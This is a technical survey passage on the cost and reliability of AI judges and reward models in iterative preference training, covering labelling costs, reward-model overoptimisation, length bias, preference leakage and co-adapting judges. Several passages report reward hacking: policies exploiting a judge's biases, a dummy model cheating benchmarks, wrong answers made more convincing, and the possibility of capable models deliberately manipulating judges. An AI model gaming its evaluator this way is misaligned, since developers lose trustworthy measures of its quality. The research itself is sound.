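|---|---|---|
| Sampling five responses per prompt | 80 A100 GPUs for 18 to 24 hours | about $6,000 |
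| Rating by GPT-4 Turbo | 450 million tokens read, 60 million written | about $34,000 |
| Training | 16 A100 GPUs for 12 to 24 hours | roughly $600 to $1,600 |

Rating made up more than 80% of the cost of a round. Each query used about 4,500 tokens of input and 600 of output, and cost 34 cents. Rosset and colleagues had chosen a cheaper method than comparing responses in pairs, which would have taken 15 queries for each prompt with six responses.

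Sampling and rating cost about $240,000 over six rounds. The cost breakdown leaves out the 600,000 gold responses that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The last round cost about as much as each of the others but raised the length-controlled (LC) win rate by only one point.

An error in the ratings can multiply these costs. Each round builds on the one before, so Rosset and colleagues warn that the only remedy is to "roll back" to the round where the error began. If an error began in the second round and they noticed it after the fifth, they would have to repeat four rounds, which would cost about $160,000.

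The price of judging depends heavily on the model and the date. Rosset and colleagues paid an average of about $67 per million tokens. At the prices assumed in the example above, the same tokens would have cost $1,500, and sampling would have been the largest expense. Rosset and colleagues' bill was also high compared with the bill for Tülu 3's GPT-4o ratings, from the same period. Those ratings cost less than 4 cents per prompt, by Geng and colleagues' figures.

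The three-round run by Tsai and colleagues needed one GPT-4o call per prompt for the gold response and another for the ratings. That comes to about 128,000 calls for 63,967 prompts, and they recorded about 126,000. They reported that in each round, sampling took three to four hours on four A100 GPUs, and training took six to eight. Rating took five to six hours of API time, which they cut to about two by sending many queries at once. The whole run took 35 to 45 hours, or 140 to 180 GPU-hours.

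Tsai and colleagues used about one twenty-fifth as much GPU time per prompt for sampling as Rosset and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference, but software may account for much of it, since Tsai and colleagues generated responses with vLLM, which is designed for fast inference. They also used fewer computing resources for training by using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

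In one of their experiments, the policy did about as well when it wrote one response per prompt as when it wrote five, which suggests an easy way to save. With one response, the number of calls stays the same, but the judge reads two responses instead of six, and the policy writes a fifth as much text.

Switching to an open-weight judge removes the fee per call but requires hardware. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs. Mistral Large 2 needs at least four. A laboratory that already has GPUs for training can use them for judging between training stages if they have enough memory.

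### The price of a human label

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the speed and price of four kinds of labeller in *TS-Align*. They took their own measurements for the models and used figures from AlpacaEval's developers for the humans.

| Labeller | Items per second | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa reward model, 0.37 billion parameters | 23.19 | no fee |
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 14.60 | no fee |
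| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55 | $0.00046 |
| A person | 0.027 | $0.30 |

A human judge takes about 37 seconds and costs about 30 cents per item, roughly 650 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing one pair of responses for each of 20,000 prompts would cost $6,000 and take 206 hours with human judges, while GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $9.20 and take ten hours. Specialists such as doctors or lawyers would presumably charge far more.

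Human labels are still affordable if a method needs few of them. The 2,000 seed labels in SPA would cost $600 at this rate.

A higher fee per label also does not necessarily produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds of training with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, and the resulting policy won 62.14% of its comparisons with the starting model. With the small RoBERTa reward model, which has no fee, the policy won 66.89%. The reward model had the advantage of choosing the best and worst of 16 responses, while GPT-3.5 Turbo compared only two. But scoring 16 responses was practical because of the reward model's speed and low cost.

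### A small judge first, then a large one

TS-Align combines the small reward model with the larger UltraRM-13B. In each of two rounds, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 30,000 prompts. The small model scores all 480,000 to find the best and worst response to each prompt. UltraRM then scores only those two, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. UltraRM therefore scores 60,000 responses per round instead of 480,000.

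Zhang and colleagues also retrain the small model after each round, using its original training data and the pairs that the large model, UltraRM, has ordered, so that it makes better selections in the next round.

| Judge | Average win rate after round 1 (%) | After round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model only | 65.05 | 66.89 |
| TS-Align | 65.70 | 69.70 |
| UltraRM only | 67.55 | 72.09 |

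These are win rates against the starting policy, Alpaca-7B, averaged over seven sets of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. After two rounds, TS-Align achieved a little over half of UltraRM's advantage over the small model, while UltraRM scored an eighth as many responses as it did when used alone.

The time saved is much smaller than that fraction suggests. At the measured speeds, UltraRM would need about 9.1 hours to score every response in a round. TS-Align needs 5.7 hours for the small model and 1.1 for UltraRM, so it saves only a quarter of the time. UltraRM has 35 times as many parameters as the small model but took only 1.6 times as long per response in this test. The method would save far more with a large model billed per call.

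TS-Align still depends on the stronger judge, UltraRM, to order every training pair, and it passes on that judge's weaknesses to the small model. UltraRM wasn't trained to recognise harmless responses, and it agreed with people on only 39.4% of comparisons in a harmlessness test. Over two rounds of learning from UltraRM, the small model's accuracy on the same test fell from 57.1% to 48.6%, while its average accuracy on the five helpfulness tests rose from 54.8% to 61.1%.

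A retrained small model can also judge for other policies without further calls to the large model. Zhang and colleagues used theirs for one round of DPO on a version of Mistral 7B, which then won 70.38% of its comparisons with the model it started from. Using the small model's original version instead gave 69.63%, so most of the result didn't depend on what the small model had learned from UltraRM. However, both versions had been trained on UltraFeedback, so some of their preferences came from GPT-4.

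### Choosing which pairs to label

DNO discards many pairs because their ratings are too close, but by then the judge has rated every response. In one of Tsai and colleagues' experiments, requiring a lead of five points left 1,815 training pairs, compared with 148,764 for a lead of one point. A stricter rule shortens training, which costs less than judging, but doesn't reduce the cost of judging.

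Yang and colleagues instead select response pairs before judging. Their policy, based on Llama 3 8B, generates eight responses per prompt. They compute each response's implicit reward and keep the pair whose rewards differ least, because the policy's ranking of those two is least certain. From the pairs kept across all prompts, they send the judge only the half with the smallest differences.

Suppose four responses have implicit rewards of 0.10, 0.40, 0.45 and 1.20. The usual rule would pair the responses scoring 0.10 and 1.20, while Yang and colleagues' rule sends the judge those scoring 0.40 and 0.45. The policy can already rank the first pair with some confidence, so labeling that pair would probably teach it less.

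Their measurements fit this reasoning. The implicit reward ordered the selected pairs correctly about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 61% to 63% for pairs with large differences. Pairs with the smallest differences produced the best policies, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest differences.

Over three rounds, Yang and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs from 10,000 prompts each time. The policy improved in every round when they chose the pairs with the smallest differences. With randomly chosen pairs, it improved at first and then got worse. They also tried dividing 30,000 prompts unevenly between the rounds:

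| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate judged by PairRM (%) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

They recommend using more of the budget in early rounds, because the improved policy then generates better responses for later rounds. The table supports avoiding the opposite plan, which uses more of the budget in later rounds, but the results for the other two plans are too close to show which is better.

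A judge that scores all eight responses to 10,000 prompts reads 80,000 responses per round, and this selection reduces that to 10,000. However, the experiments compared ways of choosing the same number of pairs, so they don't show that selected pairs match the results of scoring everything.

The method needs only labels from the judge, but it needs them in every round. Yang and colleagues meant the judge to be a person and used PairRM as a substitute. They treat all pairs as taking equal effort to label, although a person may need longer to decide between two similar responses. People may also disagree more often on such pairs, which would make their labels noisier than PairRM's.

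### Sending only the doubtful labels to people

A language model can label most pairs cheaply if people correct the ones it gets wrong. The difficulty is finding those pairs without paying people to check everything. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset:

1. A general language model labels every pair, following a description of the task and some examples.
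2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the group sorts them by the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.
4. People label some of the pairs near the bottom of this list, where the reward model disagrees with its own training labels.
5. A new reward model trains on the corrected labels and the most reliable of the original ones, and the process repeats.

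The method automatically reverses the original labels at the very bottom of the list because they are very likely to be wrong, so people don't label that part. The group sets the cut-off by finding where the differences near the top of the list stop falling steeply. If the difference there is +2, the method reverses every label with a difference below −2, and people start labelling from −2.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. They report that people labelled only 6% to 7% of the pairs, yet the labels were about as accurate as those in a fully human-labelled dataset. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the full set of human labels.

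For 20,000 pairs, people would label 1,200 to 1,400 rather than all 20,000. At 30 cents per pair, the cost of human labeling would fall from $6,000 to between $360 and $420. The language model's initial labels would add about $66 at the prices in the earlier example.

The stronger model still supplies most of the labels, and this method finds its mistakes best when they are inconsistent. If the stronger model always prefers the longer response, the reward model will learn the same preference and score those pairs confidently, so people may never check them. The group does ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 20 of 20,000 pairs. That is enough to notice a badly misunderstood task but probably not a moderate bias.

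RLTHF starts from a fixed set of response pairs. In an iterative loop, the policy writes new responses every round, so people would have to correct labels again each round, although a reward model trained on the corrected labels could do some of the later judging.

### One teacher answer as a reference

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's answers but not its ratings. The method is for organisations that run a small model on their own machines. The teacher answers each prompt once, and the small model first trains to imitate those answers. It then writes $K$ responses to each prompt and scores them, using the teacher's answer, called the *anchor*, as a reference.

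The model also scores the anchor itself. Subtracting the anchor's score from each response's score gives a margin $r_k$, and the method turns the margins into target shares for the responses:

$$D(k) \propto \sigma(\gamma r_k)\,\exp(r_k/\tau)$$

The settings $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the shares favour the best responses. Suppose both are 1 and three responses have margins of 0.5, 0 and −1 relative to the anchor. Their shares are then 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06. Training moves the policy's relative probabilities for the three responses towards these shares, with a KL penalty for drifting from the model that imitated the teacher.

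Kou and colleagues compare their method, which needs $N$ teacher calls for $N$ prompts, with one where the teacher scores every response separately, which needs $NK$. The saving is smaller relative to DNO, where the teacher rates all the responses to a prompt together and the total is $2N$ calls. In the earlier example with 20,000 prompts, the developer would still pay about $100 for the teacher's answers but nothing for ratings.

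They report that the method beat both imitation alone and using a teacher as judge on writing, mathematics and image captioning, with no more teacher calls. They also prove that the shares follow the order of the model's scores and concentrate on the responses it scores highest. Neither result tests whether the model scores responses correctly. If it scores a wrong answer above a correct one, the shares will favour the wrong answer.

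A reference answer should make the scoring easier, though. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes in grading mathematics when it could see a reference solution. The anchor gives a small model similar help, but its quality depends on the teacher. The policy also learns from the teacher's answers in both stages, so the method still relies heavily on a stronger model to write answers, though it no longer needs one to judge them.

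Other methods, such as DP3O, save by avoiding new responses altogether.

### Access, privacy and terms of use

Using a provider's model as the judge also makes the training run depend on that provider. Tsai and colleagues retried each failed call up to three times. They also had to discard incomplete replies, so they paid for some ratings they couldn't use.

A provider can also change or withdraw a model. If the judge changes between two rounds, the policy trains towards one set of preferences and then another, and the average ratings from the two rounds are no longer comparable. The same problem arises when someone repeats an experiment later. A developer who downloads an open-weight judge can keep the same version as long as necessary.

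Privacy can rule out an outside judge even when the price is acceptable. Companies often want to train on customer conversations or internal documents, which they may not be allowed to send to a provider. Xu and colleagues note that when a firm tunes a model for another company, only the customer's own experts may be allowed to see all the data, so the firm can't read it to improve the judge's instructions. Their method, RLTHF, reduces the labeling those experts have to do, but a language model still has to read every pair, so it must run somewhere the customer trusts.

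The anchor method has a similar gap. The policy's responses stay on the organisation's own machines, but every prompt goes to the teacher. If the prompts are confidential, the organisation needs a teacher it can run locally, or prompts with the private details removed.

The large providers' terms have generally restricted customers from using a model's outputs to develop competing models. Ratings are outputs, just as gold responses are, so a developer who uses a proprietary model only as a judge could still break such a rule, depending on its wording and on what counts as a competing model. In February 2026, Anthropic published a statement on distillation that reportedly describes other developers using Claude as a grader. Running an open-weight judge avoids the provider's service terms, though the model's licence may set its own conditions.

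## What a judge's errors do over successive rounds

Using the same judge in every round is the cheapest way to run the loop, but it repeats that judge's mistakes each time. If the judge slightly overrates some feature of a response, the policy learns to produce more of it. The next round's samples then contain more of that feature, the judge overrates them again, and the policy learns to add still more.

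The exact solution behind DPO shows how this adds up. With a fixed judge and a reference model that resets every round, $T$ ideal rounds produce

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(T\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose 20% of the policy's responses contain padding, the judge scores those responses 0.07 points too high, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each round then doubles the odds of a padded response relative to an equally good plain one. Over three rounds, the share of padded responses rises from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%, even though the judge does not become less accurate.

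A fixed reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's text grows less like the data the reward model was trained on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model mostly has to extrapolate to text it has never seen.

### When the judge's score and real quality diverge

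Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller judges on most of those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller judges.

The standard's score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score showed no such reversal. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality followed

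$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the judge. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the policy is no better than when it started.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different kinds of error. Random noise in the judge's scores affects $a$. Picking the highest-scoring responses partly selects for scores that are too high by chance, so the real gain is smaller than the gain in score. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, a response that scores 2 points above the mean has an expected true quality 1.5 points above it. Normally distributed noise shrinks the gain but doesn't make the policy worse.

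The downturn probably comes from extrapolation, which affects $b$. If longer answers are better throughout the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length. The policy may then write answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the judge still rewards it. Larger judges had a smaller $b$, and more training data also improved the results. A KL penalty only stopped training earlier on the same curve, though the group warns that this may depend on the training settings.

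DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured DPO and similar methods by their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and found that the same formula fitted the results well.

### Does retraining the judge help?

Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new judge in every round. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts a new curve, the total gain is

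$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b \ln k)$$

With the constants from the example, the gain from one round peaks at 1.36, while three rounds could reach 4.08. Retraining reduces only the loss from extrapolation, because $a$ stays the same. The formula also assumes that every round gains as much as the first.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter judges. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. They trained a new judge on these labels, then trained the policy against that judge with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They repeated most configurations eight times.

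Retraining reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. After one round, the score from the 7-billion-parameter standard fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the SFT model still scored above zero at such divergences. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, so later rounds did not match the first, as the formula assumes they do.

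The results also depended on what each round carried over from the last. The best judges trained on all the labels collected so far, which gave them up to four times as much data. But judges trained on only the newest labels, or on a mixed sample of the same size, also did better than the first round's judges, so fresh labels helped even without more data. Averaging several rounds' judges did not beat using the newest one at this size, but with 160-million-parameter judges, combining them worked almost as well as training one judge on all the labels.

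Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was safest. A policy that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a mixture of older and newer weights worked better than continuing, but the policies that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

Most iterative DPO systems start each round from the previous round's policy, the practice that failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Many also keep the judge fixed. However, those experiments trained very small models for thousands of steps with almost no KL penalty. A typical DPO loop makes about one pass over the data in each of three rounds, so it may stop before performance starts to decline.

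Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move when its judge has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality between responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.01 and the number of comparisons $M$ is 10,000, the bound stops rising once $K$ reaches 5.3. With ten times as many comparisons, it stops rising at $K = 7.6$, and the largest possible gain is only 20% higher.

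The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula's dependence on the amount of data explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so a comparison gives the judge no information about other responses. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about their quality. Collecting new labels on an improved policy's responses breaks that assumption, so the bound applies to a judge trained once and not to one retrained every round.

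### Length

The best-documented error is a preference for long answers, which affected UltraRM and PairRM. DNO's answers more than doubled in length in the first round. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the loop with and without a length penalty to see how much this preference mattered.

The policy was OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral. The judge was Starling-RM-34B, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings in a dataset called Nectar. The first round trained the policy on the two top-ranked Nectar responses to each prompt. In the next two rounds, the policy generated two responses per prompt and Starling picked the better one.

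The penalty adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The lengths are in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is +2, and the update starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.88, so the policy initially learns about seven times as strongly from this pair. Liu and colleagues applied the penalty only from the second round, because answers after the first round were about as long as those of the leading models.

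| Training | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO, one round | 29.6 | 30.4 | – | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Without the penalty, answers grew to four times the length of the starting model's. In one example, a user asks why the moon is visible during the day. The policy's reply is a long numbered list, which includes the claim that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

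The penalty removed most of the extra length and raised the length-controlled win rate by five points. Two further rounds with the penalty added about 21 points on AlpacaEval, but the Arena-Hard score ended slightly lower than after a single round. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 65.8%. Over the same rounds, Starling's average score for the training responses kept rising, from −6.57 to −4.31.

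A length penalty corrects one known error, but the policy can still exploit others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation in DPO-type methods and may have made it worse. In those experiments, smaller models relied more than larger ones on simple features such as length.

### Judges that favour related models

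A judge's bias toward a particular model's style is harder to measure than response length, which developers can count in tokens. *Self-preference*, the tendency of models to rate their own writing higher, could already have favoured GPT-4 Turbo's gold responses in DNO.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a less direct version, in which a judge favours student models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. This bias is hard to separate from quality, because a good teacher may produce a good student. Comparing judges on the same answers helps separate the two. If a student trained on GPT-4o's text wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o judges them, but 50% when an unrelated model judges the same answers, the difference must come from the judges.

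The paper's *preference leakage score* measures how strongly judges favour their own students. Tsai and colleagues report that it averages about 24% when the same model generates the training data and judges the results, and about 3% to 9% when the two models only belong to the same family. The bias was stronger for smaller students and some types of question, and was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Most loops in this field are exposed to this bias because they train small policies on open-ended requests.

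In the DNO replication, GPT-4o both wrote the gold responses and evaluated the finished policies, which matches the case with the 24% average. That average can't be used to work out how many points of the policy's gain came from leakage, because it was measured with different students and tests. The scores do suggest that an evaluator from another model family would be fairer.

### What a higher score from the training judge means

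A score can also rise without any improvement. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a fake model that gave the same irrelevant response to every question scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Some judges can give very high scores to worthless text, even when the scores are corrected for length. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but it pushes a policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, so it can find milder versions of the same weakness by accident.

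A higher score from the training judge shows only that the policy has moved towards that judge's preferences. For example, PairRM ranked the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy.

A judge from another model family gives better evidence if it doesn't share the first judge's biases. Problems with known answers avoid such biases, but they cover only some user requests. For open-ended requests, the most direct check is to have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

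### Updating the judge with the policy

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, try to keep the judge up to date without paying for new labels. They assume that a policy's answers usually get better after a round of training, so the older answers can serve as the rejected responses when the judge trains.

The policy was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the judge was an open reward model of the same size. One cycle goes like this:

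1. The policy writes five responses per prompt, the judge scores them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.
2. The judge compares several saved versions of the new policy with the old one on 2,000 prompts, and the group keeps the version with the highest win rate.
3. The old and new policies each answer a separate set of prompts, and the new policy's answer becomes the preferred one.
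4. The group discards a pair if the judge strongly disagrees with that label.
5. The judge trains on the remaining pairs, together with some pairs that it had labelled itself.
6. The policy trains for another round with the updated judge.

In the fourth step, "strongly" means by more than one standard deviation of the judge's scores for the old answers. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the group drops a pair in which the judge scored the new answer 2 points lower than the old one. It keeps a pair with a 1-point difference, and the judge learns to prefer the new answer. Only pairs that contradict the judge's scores can change its preferences.

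| Training | LC win rate, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, fixed judge | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Mutual-Taught | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |

The starting model scores 23.1%, so Mutual-Taught gained 31 points in two rounds. Its final 6.9-point lead over iterative DPO overstates the benefit of updating the judge, because Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first round, when both methods had used the same judge. Choosing the best saved version of the policy may explain part of that early lead, and the two methods also used different learning rates.

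In another experiment, which better isolates the judge's effect, the group trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one round with each version of the judge and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The LC win rate was 42.0% with the original judge, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. Updating the judge therefore also improved results for a policy that had played no part in the judge's training.

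The judge improved on some other tests. When the original and final versions of the judge each chose among the policy's responses, GPT-4 preferred the final version's choice 67.3% of the time and the original's 12.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. On RewardBench, the judge's average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of that increase came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. Despite these gains, the policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.2% to 70.7%.

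The main risk is that the policy and the judge reinforce each other's errors. The original judge determines what the policy learns in the first round, and the method then retrains the judge on the assumption that the new policy's answers are better. If the original judge overrated long answers, the new answers would be longer, and the retrained judge would favor length even more. Shi and colleagues limit this by choosing the shortest response among those with above-average scores. Even so, the judge's second update raised the Mistral policy's raw win rate by 6 points but its length-controlled rate by only 1.3, which may mean that the judge had come to favor longer answers.

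A longer run shows why the judge can't always detect when training has gone wrong. The group divided the policy's prompts into four rounds:

| Round | Judge prefers the new policy to the previous one (%) | LC win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

In the fourth round, the judge still preferred the new policy, although the policy's AlpacaEval score had fallen by 4.6 points. Shi and colleagues therefore stop when the judge's preference for the new policy falls below 60%. That rule caught the decline here, but it relies on the judge's preference weakening as the policy gets worse, which might not happen if the judge had come to fully share the policy's faults.

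The main difference from the retraining that Wolf and colleagues tested is that Mutual-Taught updates its judge using only the assumption that training made the policy better. Wolf and colleagues' judges received fresh labels from a larger outside model in every round, so new information could correct old mistakes. A policy that judges itself has a similar problem. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge gradually learned to give almost everything a high score.

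### Judges weaker than the model they assess

The available evidence doesn't clearly show that a more capable policy exploits a weak judge sooner. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a judge with only 12 million. The larger policy gained less because it started out better. Both policies reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and true quality was about the same. They compared only two sizes, and they warn that far more capable models might manipulate a judge deliberately, which these experiments couldn't test.

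Judges with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than guessing, and judges of every size learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above these thresholds, a judge can be much weaker than the policy and still be useful in training, as PairRM was, partly because random mistakes tend to cancel out.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in evaluation because they directly affect the reported score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections. It recommends including the judge's error rates when calculating the score.

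Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts 65% of its answers. If training raises the model's accuracy to 90%, the judge accepts 75%, so a 20-point improvement looks like a 10-point one. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for this.

The correction fails if training changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the model is still right only 70% of the time but has learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, so the judge now accepts 60% of them. The judge then accepts 74% of all answers, almost the same share as for the model that had really improved.

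People can correct for the judge's errors by checking a sample of the answers, but a weak judge doesn't save them much work. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this use of judges, and a simple case shows how such a limit arises. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls only by a fraction $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.44, and this maximum approaches one half as both accuracies approach 100%. A judge that is no more accurate than the model can therefore save less than half of the human labels in this case.

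The limit applies to measuring how good a model is. It doesn't rule out training a model with a weaker judge, but it makes verifying that the training worked harder to do with limited resources.

### The main cases compared

| Judge | Where its preferences come from | Updated between rounds? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained beforehand (Snorkel AI, SPPO) | human choices and GPT-4's ratings | no | overrates long answers and drifts out of date |
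| GPT-4 model that also writes gold responses (DNO) | the provider's own training | no | may favour its own students, especially if it also evaluates them |
| Larger open-weight model (DNO replication) | the developer's own training | no | gains levelled off in later rounds |
| The policy, prompted (Self-Rewarding) | a small set of human rankings | yes, with the policy | scores bunch together near the top of the scale |
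| The policy's implicit reward (SPA, DICE) | GPT-4's labels on the first pairs | yes, with the policy | strengthens biases the policy has already learned |
| Reward model with fresh outside labels (Wolf and colleagues) | a larger reward model | yes | needs new labels every round, and some over-optimisation remains |
| Reward model trained on old and new answers (Shi and colleagues) | its original training, and the assumption that newer answers are better | yes | judge and policy can drift together |
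| Answer key | known correct answers | not needed | accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| No judge, larger model's answer always preferred (delta learning) | a ranking of the models | no | the policy may learn the larger model's style |
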